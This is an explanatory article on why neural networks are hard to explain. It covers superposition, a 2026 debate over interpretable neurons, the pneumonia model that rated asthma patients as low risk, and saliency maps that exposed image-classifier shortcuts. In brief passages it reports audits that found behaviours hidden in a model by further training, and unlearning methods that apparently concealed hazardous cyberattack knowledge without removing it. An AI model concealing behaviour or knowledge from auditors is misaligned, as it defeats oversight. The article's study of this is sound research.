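# Black-box neural networks and whether explanations can trace unwanted outcomes to their causes

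## Why neural networks are hard to explain, and what tracing a cause would take

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Its designers choose the steps, but the numbers that determine the result are set during training, when a computer adjusts them until the program's answers fit a large set of examples. Neural networks read X-ray images, score loan applications and rank job applicants. The language models behind chatbots are very large neural networks. When a network refuses a creditworthy applicant or misses a disease, nobody can trace the error to a faulty line of code, because no single line produced it.

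For this reason people call neural networks black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot understand how the system gets from one to the other. Some researchers respond with post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate procedure generates after training. Others prefer interpretable models, whose decision rule a person can read and follow, and they call choosing such a model from the start transparency by design. Whether either approach can show what caused an unwanted outcome well enough for someone to correct it depends on what exactly is hard to see inside a network.

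### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is made of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function replaces any negative sum with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the features, which are individual inputs such as an applicant's income or one pixel of a photograph. Each later layer takes the results of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer.

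A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input, change with each input. People are asking about activations when they ask why a network refused a particular applicant, and about weights when they ask why it refuses such applicants in general.

In the most common form of training, each example has a label, the answer that the network should learn to give. A chest X-ray might be labeled "pneumonia". The computer runs the example through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this, often many millions of times, and nobody writes down a reason for any of the weights.

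### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three problems that people call "opacity". The first is secrecy. A company may keep its model private to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming it, and a court order or an auditor with access can end that. The second is a lack of technical literacy. Most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics, so publishing the model does little for them by itself, though teaching or an expert adviser may help. The third is complexity that remains even when the owner has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert, because the model's arithmetic does not come in steps that match the way people reason.

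Explanation methods are meant to address this last kind, which the builders of the models face too. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, write that they know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why those operations result in the behaviour they see. They add that this makes failures hard to diagnose and fix.

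A network small enough to compute by hand has the same property in miniature. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons in the middle:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. All the numbers in the network are visible, but no single one is enough to work out that rule. The effect of x1 depends on x2, even though both weights on x1 are positive. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x2 is 1. The average effect of x1 over these two cases is therefore zero, and the same is true of x2, although the two inputs together completely determine the output.

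We can also trace how training produces the weight of −2. Suppose that every other number is already set and that this weight starts at −1. For the input (1, 1), the network then gives 2 − 1 = 1, while the label is 0. If training reduces the squared error with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.2 and the output falls to 0.8. The next step takes the weight to −1.36 and the output to 0.64, and so on towards −2. The other three rows of the table don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero in all of them. The weight therefore moves to −2 entirely because of the label on one example. If that label had been 1, the weight would have stayed at −1 and the network would have learned a different rule, "at least one".

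### What scale adds

Anyone can work out the small network's rule in a minute or two because it has only four possible inputs. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion. In a large network, each training example also affects many weights, and many examples affect each weight, so there is no longer a simple link between one label and one weight.

The number of possible interactions also grows with the number of features. In the example, the effect of x1 depends on x2. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples that could interact in this way. A list that gives each feature a single score can't show these interactions.

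Concepts are also hard to locate in a network, because a concept often corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and one neuron takes part in the patterns of several concepts. It would be convenient, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition*, if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Researchers call a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things polysemantic. A well-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

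The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing concepts as directions in the space of its activations, with more concepts than the space has dimensions. For example, the activations of two neurons form a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When the first concept is present alone, a test for either of the others gives −½ instead of 0, and a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes this error. When two concepts are present together, each registers at only half its strength. The arrangement therefore works well if the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of things in the world. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have an enormous number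 of nearly perpendicular directions.

The essay's title warns against confusing polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several concepts, with superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If one concept activates two neurons equally and another activates the first positively and the second negatively, both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because there are only two concepts. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition. This distinction mattered a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

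### The 2026 dispute over how tangled networks are

If superposition is widespread, nobody can learn much by looking at neurons one at a time. Many researchers accepted this view and trained a second model to study in place of the first. This was usually a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the first model's activations as a longer list of concepts that researchers hope are cleaner. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay against this view, which he had helped to establish. He argues that he and others had misread the main evidence.

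Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Earlier researchers had looked for a feature that cats and cars might share, such as sleekness, and found none. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. His more general evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense to him, but 99 to 100 per cent did after he retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated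 things.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures grew by association during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on how "one thing" is defined, which is a large limitation for a claim about how many things a neuron does.

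The first replies were mixed. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not change his view of the field, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he objected that the work stretches the word "readable" too far.

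On 10 November, Goodfire published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those groups to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

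The second test is more convincing. The first is easy to pass because it uses random text for comparison, so the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Denver. The replacement test checks how strongly the neuron activates on each token, as well as whether it activates, but only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their claim, which is milder than the essay's title, is that a neuron's strong activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

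Support came from outside the company in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The study looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, which seem unrelated until one sees that the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model.

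Another objection is that larger models tend to need more neurons to process each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong account inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's limit of 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary models, meaning those that are not mixture-of-experts.

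These findings do not contradict Goodfire's, and they may matter more to anyone who wants to trace an outcome. In the two-input network, one middle neuron counts the ones and the other detects a pair, so two words are enough to label each. The rule still lies in how the output combines them. If a single prediction draws on 286,000 activations, someone with a good description of every neuron would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce it. A particular behaviour may, however, depend on far fewer neurons than the general quality of the predictions does.

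Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers to which every layer of a language model adds its results, because the need for compression is greatest there. She thinks superposition would cause too much interference in the neurons themselves. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, worked with steering vectors, lists of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. He trained two that each worked well for one task and found that their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third. A single vector also produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. As in the x1-and-x2 example, knowing what each part of a real language model does alone is not enough to predict what the parts do together.

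The descriptions may also depend on which texts the researchers used. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether they hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and for patterns new to the model. Unwanted outcomes tend to come from unusual inputs, so a description that works on ordinary text could fail just when somebody needs it. As of early December 2026, the case that neurons can be understood looks considerably stronger than it did a year earlier, but the case that a model's behaviour can be understood has changed much less.

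### Four places where a cause can lie

Even a complete account of a network's neurons would cover only part of what people mean when they ask what caused a bad decision. Suppose a benefits office uses the two-input network to approve a household allowance. Each input records whether one of two partners has filed a claim, and an output of 1 means the office pays. The office refuses a couple whose recorded inputs were both 1.

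The cause may be in the input. Perhaps only one partner filed, and a scanner registered the form twice. If someone corrects the record, the office pays.

The cause may lie in the model's internal computation. The second neuron became active, and its weight of −2 cancelled the count. Changing that weight to −1 would get the couple paid without changing any other row of the table.

The cause may lie in the training, which covers the data, the labels and, for models that learn by trial and error, the reward signal (a score the model is trained to raise). The −2 came from a label. If clerks in earlier years mistook every second form for a duplicate and refused the claim, the network has learned their mistake, and the office needs to correct the labels and retrain it.

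The cause may instead lie in human choices about the network's purpose and use. Somebody decided that the network should predict what clerks used to do, which is not the same as what the law entitles a couple to. Somebody also decided that its output would settle a claim without review. The network's weights and activations don't contain either decision, so inspecting the network won't reveal them.

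All four accounts can be true of the same refusal, and they lead to different repairs by different people. Some repairs also last longer than others. For example, the engineer's new weight will drift back to −2 the next time the office trains the network on the old labels.

### Faithfulness, and what tracing requires

An explanation of a neural network can sound sensible and still be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as a measure of how well an explanation fits a model, and they say explanations of a network's internals should be causal and falsifiable.

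An explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. For example, one might explain the two-input network as taking the difference between its inputs and ignoring the sign. This gives the correct answer in all four rows of the table, and one could build a network that does work this way. But for x1 = x2 = 0.5, which is outside the table, the difference is 0, while the actual network gives 1. Setting h2 to zero for the input (1, 1) also changes the output from 0 to 2, which one could not predict from the explanation. An explanation that only fits the cases already checked may fail on the next one, and a correction based on it may have no effect.

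To trace an unwanted outcome to its cause, an explanation must therefore do more than satisfy people. It must first name a factor in terms that somebody can check. "Layer 28, neuron 2,760" alone does not meet this standard, "the neuron that adds the name John" comes closer, and "the second claim form" meets it fully.

Next, changing the factor has to change the outcome. This test separates causes from things that merely accompany them, but it can miss causes. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. A neuron may still have played a part even if switching it off makes no difference, since others may carry the same information.

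Finally, the finding has to point to a correction, and a true causal statement can still mislead about what to correct. "Withdraw one of your two claims and we will pay" names a factor and correctly predicts the result, but it leaves the faulty rule in place for the next couple. Something similar can happen inside a model. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a language model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The methods lowered the models' scores on test questions, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

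## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several computer models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable, and admit the others to hospital. A neural network was among the most accurate models, but the team decided against trying it on patients because a different model contained a rule that rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

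### How much better the network was

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. Each record had 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their neural network was tiny by today's standards, with eight neurons in its middle layer and about 600 weights. They still described its "black-box nature" as a weakness, because it was hard to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

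In the test, each model selected a set share of patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those patients had died. For shares between 10 and 60 per cent, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The network did better in a second comparison. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used a separate group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.863, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature one fixed weight, scored 0.774.

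Readable models were closer to the network than that gap suggests, and using one instead would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 in the same test, and the difference from the network's score was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as many training patients, and the researchers wondered whether the way they chose its features had hurt its performance.

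### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened next. Rich Caruana, a co-author of both comparisons, published this account about twenty years after the events. One of the methods was a program that searches the training data for if-then rules. A typical rule predicts survival for a patient who is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood. The program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

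Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that asthma patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that learned from these records might therefore lead hospitals to send asthma patients home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

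The team inferred that the network had learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same data and fitted them better. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients or without the asthma feature, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned to rate them as low risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later defended this preference for readable models in high-stakes decisions generally.

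### Generalized additive models

In 2015, Caruana and his colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalized additive model, which statisticians developed in the 1980s, has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, the probability of death. Each x_j is a feature, each f_j is a function of that feature alone, and b is a constant. The link function g puts the probability on a scale where the features' contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is usually the log-odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case where every f_j is a straight line. Generalized additive models also allow curves, so the function for age can stay flat until 50, climb, and level off at 90.

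One can explain a prediction by adding up its terms. A base risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to b = −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, which converts to a 30 per cent risk of death. If asthma contributed −0.3, for example, the risk would fall to 24 per cent.

Caruana and colleagues also included terms of the form f_ij(x_i, x_j) for selected pairs of features. The two-input network from the previous section, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, shows why such terms are useful. In any sum of the form b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2), the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). In the network, those totals are 0 and 2. Adding a pairwise term lets the sum match the network if b is ½, both single-feature terms are zero,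 and the pairwise term is +½ when the inputs differ and −½ when they match. People can read such a term as a heatmap. The model still cannot represent effects that depend on three features at once.

The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave it 56 terms in all. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. The researchers also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they compared it with, but it had more than 4,000 terms, which few people would read in full.

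### Learning the curves

The explainable boosting machine is a generalized additive model, usually with pairwise terms, that learns its functions from many small decision trees. Amsterdam later chose one for Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the training procedure. Every case starts with the same score, the log-odds of the overall rate. The algorithm then takes one feature, such as age, and fits a tiny tree that splits the cases into at most three age groups to reduce the remaining errors. It adds only a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, typically 1 per cent. If the tree would raise the score of everyone over 70 by 0.5, their score rises by 0.005. The algorithm then fits a tree for the next feature to the errors that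 are left, cycling through all the features up to 5,000 times.

Each of these trees uses only one feature, so all the age trees add up to a single function of age, which can be drawn as a curve. In a black-box model made of boosted trees, each tree can mix several features, so the trees do not add up to one curve per feature. After finishing the single-feature curves, the computer searches for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors and trains terms for them in the same way. Finally, it subtracts each curve's average over the training data from that curve and adds the average to the constant. Otherwise, one could add 3 to one curve and subtract 3 from another without changing any prediction.

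Cycling through the features in small steps also keeps the model from crediting the first feature with an effect it shares with others. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which uses an explainable boosting machine to find storm clouds in satellite images, gives this as one reason for the procedure.

### Editing by hand

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its term in the model has only two values. In the 2015 model, the value for patients with asthma was below zero, which lowered their predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues say an editor can either delete the term, which leaves the average risk score unchanged because the term averages zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

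The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and the researchers suspected that early and intensive care was again the reason. Caruana says the model did the same for heart disease, and that the rule-learning program of the 1990s had found no such rules for chest pain or heart disease. This supports the team's original caution, because if they had corrected the network for asthma and used it, similar errors would probably have remained.

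Some curves showed problems in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a tool they built for making such edits on screen and used on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the effect of asthma to zero. They call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, which they say would take further experiments to determine. They also changed the curve for age, which dropped sharply after 100, by giving the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. The age edit affected only 28 patients in their sample and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. A bad edit to a small group would therefore barely change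 overall accuracy, so the tool also reports accuracy for the affected patients alone.

Not every edit corrects a mistake. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not lower people's scores for having no debt. That may be a good policy, but it is a decision about how to treat applicants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot stop someone from editing a model to add a harmful bias.

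### Where the explanation came from

The asthma term accurately showed what the model computed, but it didn't show that intensive care had lowered these patients' risk, because treatment was not among the 46 features. The doctors supplied that explanation, and someone without their knowledge might have concluded that asthma medicine protects the lungs. For chest pain and lung disease, treatment was only a suspected explanation. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model rests on correlations, and that its curves could change if it were retrained with a feature added or removed.

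Cooper and colleagues openly stated the underlying problem in 1997. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They said that the models would need a trial with real clinicians. Asthma patients are a likely exception to the assumption, because their low risk depended on their treatment. The 2005 comparison relied on a similar assumption. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom only five had a bad outcome, but 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital.

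For the same reason, a test on past patients cannot show whether the asthma edit is right. The asthma patients in that test also received the intensive care, so a model that rates them as low risk will look more accurate than one that does not. Caruana points out that the unedited model would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care, but it is wrong for deciding who needs that care. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, one of the four places where a cause can lie, and the edit compensates for it.

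*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests a more direct repair, which is to add the missing factor behind the pattern as a feature and retrain the model. The retrained model would then probably show asthma raising the risk. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned a similar approach, using models that predict a patient's outcome separately for home and hospital treatment. Both approaches need data that the original records lacked.

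### When features share an effect

A curve can also mislead when two features tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two features almost always have the same value x, and the correct risk score is also x. One model might learn ½x for each feature, while another might learn 2x for the first and −x for the second. The two models make the same predictions whenever the features are equal, but in the second model the second feature appears to lower risk. An expert who deleted that suspicious term would double almost everyone's score.

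Statisticians call this problem concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrate it on artificial data in which three features are known to act directly on the outcome. A model using those three had an average error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a feature that has no direct effect raised the average error to 0.539. Training runs differed by about as much, so it would be hard to identify the model with the right features from its accuracy. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms in housing data. The data determine the sum of the two features' curves well, but not how to divide it between them.

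Training on each feature in small turns tends to spread a shared effect across features, but it cannot determine how much of the effect belongs to each when the data are insufficient to separate them. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well, and urge caution about calling additive models interpretable. In the pneumonia data, asthma probably overlaps with wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are separate features. If someone removed asthma from the records and retrained the model, those features could take over part of asthma's effect. Deleting the asthma term after training avoids this, but does not remove any part of the effect already included in other terms.

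### An edit that made predictions worse

Curves that conflict with expert knowledge also occur outside medicine. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes this problem with explainable boosting machines in general. Hsiao and colleagues tried to correct such curves in a model of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the model treated very shallow groundwater as protective. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at just two of them. They suspect the real reason was soil type, which the data did not include.

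They replaced the implausible parts of the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from the river, along with parts of the related pairwise terms. The new curves agree with physics, but the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, and false alarms rose from 6.9 to 12.2 per cent of test sites. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site close to the river, the original model had correctly predicted no spreading because it treated strong shaking near a river as protective. The edited model treated it as a risk and wrongly predicted spreading.

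Hsiao and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy in return for sounder reasoning. But their test is more informative than the corresponding test on pneumonia patients, because no treatment had changed the outcomes at these sites. If they are right about the soil, the strange curves were a proxy for a missing measurement, and the edits removed the proxy without adding the measurement.

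## Image classifiers that relied on watermarks and hospital markings

Caruana's team could find and edit the asthma term because asthma was a named feature. An image classifier's features are pixels, which have no fixed meaning, so nobody can look up a weight for "horse" or "lung damage". Researchers instead use saliency maps, which are heatmaps that estimate how much each pixel contributed to one output.

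Researchers often use the maps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons irrelevant to the task. Relying on shortcuts is also called "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reacting to subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

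### A tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the small patterns in an image as a long list of statistics and learns a weight for each. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking horse photographs above the rest) of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the older method.

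The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not lower the classifier's score.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that changing the tag changes the outcome.

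The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water under them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The neural network avoided these shortcuts, and Lapuschkin and colleagues think this was partly because it had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of images. But it relied on a different shortcut, which they missed when they first inspected the heatmaps.

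### How saliency maps work

The simplest map uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score S(I) that a network gives to a class, such as "horse", for an image I. Close to one particular image, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Each number in w is a derivative, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The computer calculates all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network, much as it does when adjusting the weights during training. The map shows the size of each derivative, ignoring its sign. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, and the map shows the size of the largest.

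A gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, which can differ greatly from the feature's contribution to the result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no credit, even though x is the only input and raised the output to 1.

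Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a credit of 1. The credits always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

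The result depends on the baseline. In the first section, the benefits office's two-input network refused a couple with two recorded claims. If the baseline is no claims, both claims get zero credit, because raising both inputs together lifts the output to 1 and then brings it back to 0. If the baseline is one claim, the second claim gets −1, the whole blame for the refusal. The plain gradient gives −1 to each claim, and all three results are correct answers to different questions.

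Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline for image classifiers. Under the formula, a pixel that is already black then gets no credit, even if the network relies on its being black. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets certain reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of requirements. These results don't establish which baseline to choose.

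Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image and record in a grid how strongly each detector responds at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the grids A^k from the last convolutional layer. They calculate the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of a grid and average these gradients to get one weight for that grid. They then add up the weighted grids and replace negative totals with zero:

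a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k a_k A^k)

Here Z is the number of cells in a grid. If one detector has a weight of 0.5 and responds with 4, and another has a weight of −0.2 and responds with 5 at the same place, the map shows 2 − 1 = 1 there. The map has only 14 by 14 cells for two common networks, and the software stretches it over the image. The map can show that a corner of an X-ray matters, but often not which detail in the corner.

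Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, produced the horse heatmaps. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way to divide a classifier's output among the pixels. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

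R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the division becomes unstable, so LRP has several variants that treat them differently. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a variant that counts positive contributions double and subtracts the negative ones. The user must choose a rule, much as a user of integrated gradients must choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input.

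### COVID-19 X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected a problem with the data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Many groups had taken all their COVID-positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. Janizek explains in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then learn to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

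To test this, they trained networks of the same type on similar data. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, and the positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

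The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because all of it came from one region. However, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. These networks also did much worse on the other dataset. Simpler models did not close the gap, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team eventually audited hundreds of models to allow for chance differences between training runs.

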